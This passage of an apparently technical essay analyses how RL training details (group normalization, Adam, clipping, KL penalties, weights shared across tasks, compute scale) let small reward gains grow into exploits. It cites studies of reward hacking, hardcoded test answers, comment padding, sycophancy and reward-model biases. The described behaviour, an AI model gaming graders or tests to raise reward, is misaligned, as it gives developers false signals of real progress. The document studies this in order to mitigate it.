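In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that normalization is useful because it gives each task a suitable step size. They consider tasks with one correct answer, which earns 1 while every other answer earns 0. On such a task, the variance of the rewards limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. When the variance is low, the gradient changes slowly, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation provides it. They prove faster convergence under certain conditions. In their mathematics experiments, normalization helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. Their theory does not cover graded scores or added bonuses, which is where the collapses occurred.

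Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat a reward as true quality plus noise. By their analysis, normalization helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended requests with a reward model, removing normalization raised its win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. Normalization made little difference on mathematics with pass/fail rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the harm. After normalization, the noise in a task's update grows at least in proportion to one over the variance of its rewards.

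This advice is sound for noise, but a reliable reward can still be wrong. A grader that adds 0.01 for every unnecessary comment is perfectly consistent, so its rewards would be good candidates for normalization if reliability were the test. Normalizing them would help the policy learn to pad its code with comments.

The simplest alternative is to skip the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), because they argued that GRPO gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. (A later section covers tasks the model has nearly mastered.) With Dr. GRPO, the padded rollout in the first example again has an advantage of 0.00875, and the slow growth law for small gains applies.

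Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length. Under GRPO, a short correct answer gets a larger update per token than a long one, and a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. GRPO thus favors brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones even when length has no effect on the reward, so a behavior can become more common without any gain in reward.

Skipping the division can also keep a model from reliably learning from small rewards that developers include on purpose. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, giving it a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for the right format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but did not reliably learn the format. Ordinary GRPO had a different problem, because it gave two rollouts the same advantages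 whether their total rewards were 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then applies the developer's weights, so a reward with a small weight keeps a small influence. When Wang tried a version of this on the household tasks, training no longer collapsed, but success still ended below that of ordinary GRPO without the bonus.

Another option is to set a minimum for the spread before dividing by it. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a minimum of 0.1 when normalizing a measure of how strongly a model's internal activity suggests a shortcut. Applying the same minimum to the spread of rewards would cut the padded rollout's advantage from 2.65 to about 0.09.

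The scale of a reward can also carry information that a developer wants to keep. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model learned to forecast events under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Normalization made its probabilities too extreme, but the share of events it forecast correctly did not change significantly.

### Optimizers that rescale every weight

After the program has combined the rollouts into a gradient, an optimizer decides how far to move each weight. The usual choice for language models is Adam. For each weight it keeps two running averages: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. It then moves the weight by

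η × m ÷ (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant. If every gradient became a hundred times smaller, m and √v would both shrink a hundredfold, and the steps would stay almost the same. A weight whose gradient is small but identical at every step therefore moves at nearly the full learning rate.

Most gradients also contain noise, which enlarges v but averages out of m. How fast a weak signal moves a weight therefore depends on the signal's size relative to the noise. Suppose one weight controls only the exploit's logit, the exploit's probability is 0.001, and each batch has 256 rollouts with raw advantages. The coding exploit and the padding exploit both have an average gradient of 0.00001. A single batch's gradient is typically about 0.001 in size for the coding exploit, because each rollout passes or fails by chance, and about 0.00002 for the padding exploit. Adam would move the weight by about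 0.01η per step for the coding exploit and 0.45η for the padding exploit. With plain gradient steps the two exploits would grow equally fast, but with Adam the padding exploit, whose bonus is steady, initially grows about 45 times faster.

In a real model, most weights affect more than one behavior. If unrelated tasks also produce gradients on a weight, they enlarge v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and the exploit's share of each step shrinks. Adam therefore amplifies a weak signal most in weights that receive little gradient from other tasks. No experiment discussed here measures how often this happens with exploits.

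Adam does not undo the benefit of Dr. GRPO as long as some groups contain both successes and failures. The program adds up the gradients from all groups before Adam rescales the total, so a bonus of 0.01 stays small next to a difference of 1. If the task stopped producing such differences, the running average v would gradually fall, and the bonus could eventually produce nearly full-sized steps. Wang and Yu would not have seen this in their runs without normalization, since their models kept succeeding on many tasks.

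### Limits on each update

To save computation, a developer may update the model several times on the same batch of rollouts. Clipping keeps these repeated updates from moving the policy too far. The algorithm divides the current probability of each token by its probability when the policy sampled it. For a rollout with a positive advantage, a token stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds a limit, commonly 1.2. For a negative advantage, it stops once the ratio falls below about 0.8.

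Clipping barely affects a small raw gain. At a learning rate of 0.1, one padded rollout in a group of eight raises the probability of padding by about 0.02% of its current value without normalization, far below clipping's 20% limit. With normalization, the increase is about 7%, so three updates on one batch would reach the limit, and clipping would then slow the exploit down. If the exploit depends on a single unlikely token, that token's probability needs about 35 batches to rise from 0.001 to one half, even if every batch raises it by the full 20%. If the exploit depends on six such tokens, each can rise by 20% in one batch, so the probability of the whole sequence can nearly triple.

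The limit does not change which behavior the rewards favor. Gao and colleagues point out that it has no effect when the program makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then exactly 1. Developers sometimes loosen the upper limit so that the probability of rare outputs can grow faster, as Golechha and colleagues did with their Olmo models.

### A charge for leaving the reference model

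Normalization, Adam and clipping mostly affect how fast a policy moves. A KL penalty changes where it ends up. It charges the policy for giving outputs different probabilities from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's outputs. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

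At the optimum, no shift of probability between two outputs can improve the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every output, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

If an exploit earns Δ more reward than honest work, then under a KL penalty with weight β, the odds that the policy chooses the exploit over honest work can grow by at most a factor of exp(Δ/β).

| β | Growth in the exploit's odds for Δ = 0.01 | Final probability, starting from 0.001 |
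|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 0.002 | 148 times | 13% |
| 0.001 | about 22,000 times | 96% |

With β = 0.1, the exploit stays rare no matter how long training runs, so the clean-maximizer argument no longer describes the policy that training approaches. The policy can still learn the task under this penalty. Passing instead of failing is worth 1, so the odds of a passing program can grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. A gain of 0.4 could make the exploit 55 times as likely relative to honest work, which would raise its probability to about 5%. However, the protection disappears over a fairly narrow range of β. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 would turn a negligible exploit into the policy's usual behavior.

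The calculation treats each behavior as a single option with an average reward. That suits the padding exploit, which earns its 0.01 every time. But in the coding case, if each program always passes or always fails the tests, a sufficiently flexible policy can learn which programs pass. All passing programs earn 1, whether honest or not, so the optimum keeps them in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. The exploit's odds would then grow by a factor of at most 61/60, for any β. A real model falls between these two cases because it cannot always tell in advance which of its programs will pass.

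Group normalization can weaken the KL penalty. The GRPO objective, as Li, Zhang and colleagues write it, divides the rewards by their spread within the group but subtracts the KL term separately, without dividing it. In a group of eight rollouts whose rewards differ only by a padding bonus of 0.01, the padded rollouts' advantages exceed the others' by at least 2. At β = 0.1, the odds of padding could then grow by a factor of more than 100 million, compared with 1.1 without normalization.

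Many developers now leave the penalty out when they train models to reason. With a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to 0 because they argue that a rule-based checker makes this unnecessary, and because dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. Their argument is fair for a checker that compares a final number with the correct answer. It is much weaker for a set of tests that the policy can rewrite or pass with hardcoded answers, because these tests also become less accurate as the policy moves toward outputs that their designers did not expect.

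## How small gains add up across tasks

So far, the coding exploit has mostly been an option on a single task, but a language model trains on thousands of tasks with one set of weights. Shang and colleagues derived an equation for a single task in which outputs with similar features change one another's logits. The same equation applies across tasks. If an exploit has much the same features on every task, the model can learn it over many tasks even if the gain on any one task is too small for the model to learn it there.

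### Signal and noise over many tasks

Suppose one weight controls how often the model uses an exploit on m tasks. Each task contributes a gradient to that weight, with a small average due to the exploit's gain and random noise due to sampling. The averages all point the same way, so they add up to m times the average from one task. The noise is independent across tasks and partly cancels, so its total grows only with √m. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore m/√m = √m times that of a single task.

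| Similar tasks | Total signal | Total noise | Gain that would stand out equally on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

With 10,000 similar tasks and the same number of rollouts on each, a gain of 0.01 per task is as easy to distinguish from noise as a gain of 1 on a single task.

Sharing weights lets rollouts on every task count toward learning the same exploit, but it does not reduce the total number of rollouts the model needs. For the coding exploit, with a starting probability of 0.001, the drift took about 2.4 million rollouts to catch up with the noise. If 10,000 tasks each had a separate logit for the exploit, they would need 24 billion rollouts in all. With one shared logit, 240 rollouts per task are enough, though the total of 2.4 million is still far more than the 59,000 in an average LeetCode run by Deng and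 colleagues. If the model already uses the exploit in a fifth of its rollouts, the same formula gives only 15,000 rollouts, each of which could come from a different task.

Shared weights also speed up learning. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that similar examples produce similar gradients, which reinforce each other, and that this helps explain why neural networks learn general patterns even though they can memorize random data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) calculates that, with m examples, the training error falls m times faster if all the gradients agree than if they are at right angles, where one example's update doesn't help with another. Both papers are about learning in general, not reinforcement learning.

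There is evidence that noise cancels in this way when language models train with reinforcement learning. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measured the size of the gradient while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. Going from 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch made the gradient about 3.7 times smaller. Pure noise would have become 4 times smaller, so most of the gradient in this range was probably noise. The largest batches no longer followed this pattern, which is expected once averaging has removed enough noise for a common signal to show.

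*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies which errors cancel when a model is trained on its own majority vote. The model answers each problem several times and the most common answer counts as correct, so the reward is wrong whenever the majority is. The model's mistakes differed from problem to problem, so the updates they caused had no common direction and canceled across the batch, while training reinforced what the problems had in common. According to the paper, wrong rewards are likely to matter most when the same misconception affects many prompts, or when training returns to the same prompts until the errors accumulate. The training runs used only one model, from a family that improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness, but gradients were measured in five models from two families. A grader that favors unnecessary comments on every task makes the same error each time,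 so the resulting updates do not cancel.

### Exploits that differ from task to task

The signal grows in proportion to m only if the exploit has the same features on every task. Let ρ be the overlap between its features on any two tasks, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the equation implies that the total push toward the exploit on one task is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

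times the push from that task alone. With 10,000 tasks, an overlap of 0.01 makes the push about 101 times as strong, while the noise from the exploit's rewards grows by a factor of only 1.4. An overlap of 0.0001 merely doubles the push. With no overlap, the other 9,999 tasks contribute nothing.

Hardcoded answers are an example of exploits with little overlap, because every problem needs a different answer. The LeetCode runs had 992 problems, so each problem got about 60 rollouts. If an exploit worked on only one problem and had a starting probability of 0.001 there, the policy would have about a 6% chance of sampling it on that problem even once. The tasks could still share the general idea of writing the expected answers into the program. EleutherAI's fine-tuned models, for example, used kinds of exploit that were missing from their training examples. (A general habit of looking for loopholes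 could connect even very different exploits, as a later section discusses.)

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. With GRPO, the weight changes for different subjects had almost no overlap. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.00001, compared with around 0.1 or higher for supervised fine-tuning on examples. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The researchers explain that GRPO's advantages add up to zero on each task, so any direction that all the rollouts on a task share drops out of the update, and only the differences between rollouts remain.

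This result limits the argument about small gains less than it might seem to. If only some of the rollouts on a task contain padding, the padding is one of the differences that remain. The four subjects also shared no flaw that the model could exploit. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy in science from 34.9% to 42.5% even though the updates for different subjects were nearly at right angles, so the angle between two updates is evidently a poor guide to whether a habit will carry over.

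### The goblins

The best-known example of a habit that spread this way comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to often mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers, mostly in metaphors.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked the company to include both in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

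Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, particularly for users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did on average. This was partly because the personality's instructions asked for playful language. OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

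That figure measures how widespread the bias was, not how large it was. A habit shared across tasks can grow without being rewarded in all of them. The reward did not favor creatures in nearly a quarter of the datasets, but even if it had penalized them there by as much as it favored them elsewhere, the average push toward them would still have been about half as strong as in a favorable dataset.

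Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. We would expect this from shared weights, because adding the same amount to a rare word's logit in two situations multiplies its probability by about the same factor in both.

The spread was less even in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, a news report on the episode, compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. In the newer model, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under "Quirky", 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default personality, but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". In logits, the increase under the default personality was about 13% of the increase under Nerdy. The two models differed in many other ways, so these figures can't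 isolate the effect of the reward, but they suggest that the model had partly learned when to mention goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it was never offered with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid them.

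The case is good evidence that a habit can spread well beyond the prompts on which training rewards it. It is weaker evidence about small gains, because OpenAI did not publish the difference in reward and describes "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors. The habit was also easy to learn, because a playful metaphor fits almost any topic and the model already produced some when the prompt asked for playfulness. An exploit that gets around a safeguard may work in only one environment and require exactly the right code, so it would have far fewer chances to be reinforced.

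### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning may not have spread the goblin habit by itself. Developers often use one model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning of the same model or a later one. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the habit gets into the fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuned model then produces it even more readily. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It does not say how much of the increase came from the loop and how much from the reward.

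Supervised fine-tuning can reinforce a habit that has no advantage, because it makes everything in the examples more likely without subtracting an average. If an otherwise excellent answer mentions a goblin, fine-tuning on it makes goblin mentions more likely too. Zhu and colleagues found a larger overlap between fine-tuning updates, which may also help such a habit spread from one subject to another.

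Even a modest increase then gives the exploit a head start in the next round of reinforcement learning. Reuse can also weaken the protection from a KL penalty. With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the penalty limits growth in the exploit's odds to a factor of 2.7. But if developers fine-tune each new model on the previous one's outputs and use the result as the new reference model, the odds can grow by that factor in every generation. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a thousand could reach 13% after five generations and exceed 50% after seven.

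Reusing a model's outputs as preference data carries a similar risk. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that comparisons between these outputs can amplify a habit that merely tends to accompany the model's better answers.

### Small biases in reward models

Some studies measure the size of a bias. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated why language models overuse certain words. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue the same scientific abstracts, one from before and one from after Meta trained it on human preferences. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts of about the same length, one of which contained more of the words whose use had increased after the training. In 4,039 ratings,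 people preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

They argue that such slight preferences become entrenched at scale, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. The usual way to train a reward model converts a preference rate into a difference in reward by taking the logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, this difference could make the preferred texts 2.6 times as likely relative to the others. With β = 0.02, the factor would be about 120, more than the 84-fold increase in "nuanced".

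But the experiment does not show that this preference caused that increase. When the abstract with more of these words included "nuanced", people preferred it only 46.6% of the time. The earlier model's rate of 0.6 per million is also based on only one or two occurrences, and the two versions differ in other ways besides their preference training.

A reward model can give a consistent bonus to a feature that people favor only somewhat more often than not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 human comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one had a structure such as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Such a slight preference is hard to detect in a single comparison, but a reward model learns from many thousands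 and can then add a small bonus to every answer with the feature. Group normalization enlarges this kind of steady bonus.

To test models for such bonuses, researchers rewrote answers so that mainly one feature changed. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. These percentages measure how often a model prefers a feature, not how strongly. Across five features, including structure, wordiness, flattery and vagueness, the average correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. People also mostly liked the structured versions, so not every strong preference was a mistake.

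The direction of a bias can vary between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. An older one favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. All five penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. This bias is sizable, and a model can leave out such a phrase on almost any question, so updates from many tasks would add up.

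The same behavior can also earn more reward on some tasks and less on others, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found for flattery in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They wrote prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and had reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they repeatedly sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

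One theoretical analysis shows that under weak optimization, whether a behavior becomes more common overall depends on its average reward advantage across prompts, with more weight on prompts where the model is undecided. A minority of prompts can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose agreeing raises reward by 0.03 on 35% of prompts and lowers it by 0.01 on the other 65%, and the model is equally undecided on all of them. The average gain is 0.004. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it will learn to agree more often on all of them, including the majority where agreeing lowers its reward.

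Removing one bias may not solve the problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. They conclude that training had shifted from one bias to a related one. Short answers may simply leave less room for doubts, however. The penalty was also not small, at 4 or 8 points of reward per hundred tokens. Either way, testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers could have missed the changes in confidence and accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward and measuring its confidence and flattery as well as response length.

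## What longer runs and more compute change

Carlsmith suspected that training longer and on more data would reduce slack, bringing a trained model closer to the perfect maximizer. Whether this holds for an exploit with a small gain depends on why the policy hasn't learned it. The policy may never sample the exploit, the exploit's probability may grow too slowly, or noise may outweigh its gain. A developer can use extra compute in several ways, and they don't all address the same obstacle.

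### Ways to spend the compute

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, describe the cost of generating rollouts as a product of three numbers:

C = B × n × M.

B is the number of problems per batch, n the number of rollouts per problem, M the number of updates, and C the total number of rollouts. A developer can also collect more tasks or train a larger model.

| Extra compute goes into | Rarity | Slow growth | Noise |
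|---|---|---|---|
| More updates | More chances to sample the exploit, unless it becomes rarer | More time to grow | More time for the gain to outweigh chance |
| Larger batches | More chances per update | No direct help | Less noise in each update |
| More rollouts per task | More chances on each task | No direct help | Steadier comparisons within a task |
| More tasks | More loopholes to find | Faster if one exploit works on many tasks | Less noise if one exploit works on many tasks |
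| A larger model | The model may know more exploits and carry them out more reliably | Depends on how the model starts out | No direct help |

Published runs differ greatly in size. The LeetCode runs by Deng and colleagues averaged about 230 updates of 256 rollouts, or 59,000 rollouts in total. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, went through about 4,300 mathematics problems twice with eight rollouts per problem each time, or 69,000 in total. But *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports experiments with 8,192 or 16,384 rollouts per update, and Cheng and colleagues used up to 65,536.

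The next table applies three of these batch sizes to the coding exploit, which has a gain of 0.01 and a starting probability of 0.001.

| Threshold | Updates with 256 rollouts each | With 16,384 | With 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of a first sighting | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| The gain's effect catches up with the noise | 9,400 | 147 | 37 |
| The exploit reaches one half (exact averages, learning rate 0.1) | 506,000 | 506,000 | 506,000 |

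The first two thresholds depend on the total number of rollouts, so a run with very large batches passes them in a few dozen updates. The third depends on the number of updates, because each update moves the policy by the average over its batch, whatever the batch size. (As before, the third threshold is not a forecast for a language model.) Large batches can therefore let a gain that was lost in the noise reliably move the policy toward the exploit, but the exploit may still be rare when the run ends.

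Developers usually raise the learning rate along with the batch size. Cheng and colleagues got the best results by raising it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. By that rule, going from 256 to 65,536 rollouts per update would multiply the learning rate by 16 and cut the 506,000 updates to about 32,000, but training would use 16 times as many rollouts in total.

Even with this faster learning rate, a larger batch reduces the role of luck, which in the random-walk model depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. With one rollout per update and a learning rate of 0.1, an exploit that gains only 0.001 has a 57% chance of taking over before it becomes extremely rare. With 256 rollouts per update and a learning rate of 1.6, that chance is 99%. For a quirk that loses 0.001, the chance of taking over falls from 43% to 1%. Larger batches make training more like the clean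 maximizer in one respect, because the sign of a tiny gain determines the outcome more reliably.

In about 120,000 GPU hours of experiments on language models, Cheng and colleagues found that extra compute should go partly into more rollouts per problem, whereas in the bandit models it should go into more updates. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then leveled off, at 512 on easier problems and lower on harder ones. They attribute this to interference, in which an update that improves performance on one problem worsens it on another. Some problems that the model had solved 30–60% of the time before training ended up with a pass rate near zero. More rollouts per problem made progress more even.

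The same interference could affect an exploit, with updates on other tasks making the model use it less even though it earns more reward. More rollouts per problem might protect against this. They also help the model find rare successes. On problems the model almost never solved, large groups of rollouts mainly increased the number it solved at least once. If training rewards passing the tests, an exploit on such a problem also counts as a success, so more rollouts could help the model find it too.

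Adding tasks adds loopholes, but it also means that each task is repeated less often. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 256 to 512, the model overfit and did worse on new problems if it was trained on only 500 problems, but not if it was trained on 6,000. A model that sees the same problem repeatedly also has more opportunity to learn an exploit that works only on that problem, such as a hardcoded answer.

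### Outputs become less varied

Entropy measures how varied a policy's outputs are. Its formula is

H = −Σ π(y) ln π(y),

where the sum runs over all outputs. A policy that divides its attempts evenly among eight approaches has an entropy of 2.08. If it comes to use one approach 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.39. Each of the seven neglected approaches is then 12.5 times as rare as before.

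Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, because it makes successful outputs more common and the common ones get the most reinforcement. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy fell quickly on problems the model could already solve fairly often. Without something to counteract this, entropy often collapsed and progress stalled. On hard problems, however, an entropy bonus sometimes made both entropy and response length explode. A long run therefore tends to make a policy less varied on tasks where it often succeeds, but not necessarily on harder ones.

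Falling entropy limits how much a longer run helps with discovery. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in 100,000. If that stayed constant, a run of 59,000 rollouts would have a 45% chance of sampling it, and a run of 300,000 would have a 95% chance. If the probability instead halved every 10,000 rollouts, the chance would be 13% in the shorter run and still 13% in a run ten times as long, because the policy would be very unlikely to sample the exploit after the early rollouts.

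A large first batch avoids much of this problem. With 65,536 rollouts before the first update, the policy has a 48% chance of sampling the exploit before training narrows its outputs. Two runs with the same total number of rollouts can therefore differ considerably in what they discover.

The steady halving is only an illustration. In the simple softmax model the decline eventually slows, and in a language model shared weights could reverse it.

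### Honest reward levels off

As a model improves, its honest attempts on a task increasingly earn the same reward. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and padding the code with comments adds 0.01 in either case. The padding bonus stays the same throughout training, but the other differences in reward between attempts shrink.

| Honest pass rate | Groups of eight in which all attempts pass | Standard deviation of pass/fail rewards | Rollouts until the bonus outweighs the noise |
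|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 0.49 | 2.4 million |
| 90% | 43% | 0.30 | 900,000 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.10 | 99,000 |

(The last column again assumes that one rollout in a thousand contains the exploit.) Once the model passes 99% of the time, the bonus stands out after about one twenty-fourth as many rollouts. Every attempt also passes in most groups by then, and group normalization magnifies the bonus in those groups.

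By contrast, an exploit that replaces honest work loses its advantage as honest work improves. A hack that always passes the tests earns 0.4 more reward than honest work that passes 60% of the time, but only 0.01 more once honest work passes 99% of the time. The coding exploit, which passes 61% of the time, earns less than honest work once honest work passes 62% of the time. The long-run advantage of such exploits therefore depends on where honest reward levels off. If honest work stops improving at 60%, a hack that always passes keeps its 0.4 advantage for the rest of the run.

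*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides some evidence on exploits of this second type. In its coding environment, models hacked less when they trained on easier problems. The researchers extended all these runs from 400 steps to 800 to check whether the hacking was just slower to develop, but neither the hacking rate nor performance changed much. This is what we would expect if honest solutions already earned most of the available reward, and it is good evidence that a longer run need not lead to more hacking. It is weaker evidence about exploits with tiny gains, because their rates would look flat for most of the time they were growing.

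Once the main reward has leveled off, a secondary reward can raise or lower a model's performance, as Yang and colleagues found in their experiments. They trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Rewarding only correctness raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 35.8 to 38.7. When they added a score from a reward model, the average reached 40.2. When they instead added a reward for reasoning that differed from the other attempts on the same problem, it ended at 35.1, slightly below where it had started. The model trained with that reward had an accuracy of 13.4% on one mathematics competition, compared with 32.0% after training for correctness alone.

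None of these secondary rewards was an exploit, since the researchers chose them deliberately and hoped they would help. But a grader's accidental preference would enter training in the same way. In the run that went badly, still rewarding correctness did not prevent the damage.

As entropy falls and honest reward levels off, a longer run should do more to strengthen small habits the model already has than to produce new tricks, unless something restores the variety of its outputs. A model that already pads a fifth of its programs will keep sampling the padding, and late in training few other differences in reward compete with the bonus for it. A complicated exploit that appears once in a million rollouts is more likely to disappear before training rewards it. Stopping soon after honest reward levels off would avoid much of the period in which small bonuses have the most influence.

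### Exploits that appeared late

New tricks sometimes appear very late in training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers for seeing them.

After about 25 million episodes, or games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Ten million episodes later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a flaw in the simulation. An agent could push itself along even when it was off the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it.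 The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surfed" it to the shelter.

That is about 6,400 times as many episodes as there were rollouts in an average LeetCode run. The comparison is loose, because the hide-and-seek agents started with no knowledge, while a language model may have read about an exploit. Rarity also explains only part of the delay. As long as the ramps were free, seekers could use them, so surfing would have gained them little. It gained them more once the hiders changed their behavior. A developer who finds that an exploit offers almost nothing at one point in training therefore can't assume it will stay that way.

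Batch size also mattered. With batches of 32,000 or more short segments of play, the agents needed roughly the same number of episodes to learn to lock the ramps whatever the batch size, as the random-walk model predicts. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged. Noise is a plausible reason, though the experiment did not test for it separately.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied model size in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID response, an Atari game and blood glucose monitoring. They trained networks of very different sizes on each reward and compared the reward with the outcome they wanted.

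In one traffic simulation, the network controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the car, which briefly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. Five of the nine rewards led to bad outcomes of this kind, and in four cases the behavior changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

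These sudden shifts came from larger networks, not longer runs. The flawed reward also rose rapidly during the shifts, so the gains were not tiny. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in a separate test on the Atari game Riverraid, with a reward that penalized jerky movement too little. The outcome they wanted improved at first, then got worse as training continued. A developer who checked only the early part of the run would have concluded that the reward worked.

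Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would begin hacking. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. The simulator takes the larger model's behavior before training as an input, so the result suggests that in this environment a larger model's starting behavior mattered more than any change in how it learned. Two small models from one family are too few to show whether this holds for much larger ones.

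### Comparing finished models

Some researchers look for an effect of training by comparing finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives models work such as cleaning data or searching logs, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0–18.5%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was similar in all four types of task.

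DeepSeek built both models on the same architecture and pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore received more reinforcement learning and wasn't trained on the examples of good behavior, and either could explain the difference. The benchmark's description of the comparison is "observational". With only one model of each kind, the comparison also can't establish whether cheating increases with the amount of reinforcement learning.

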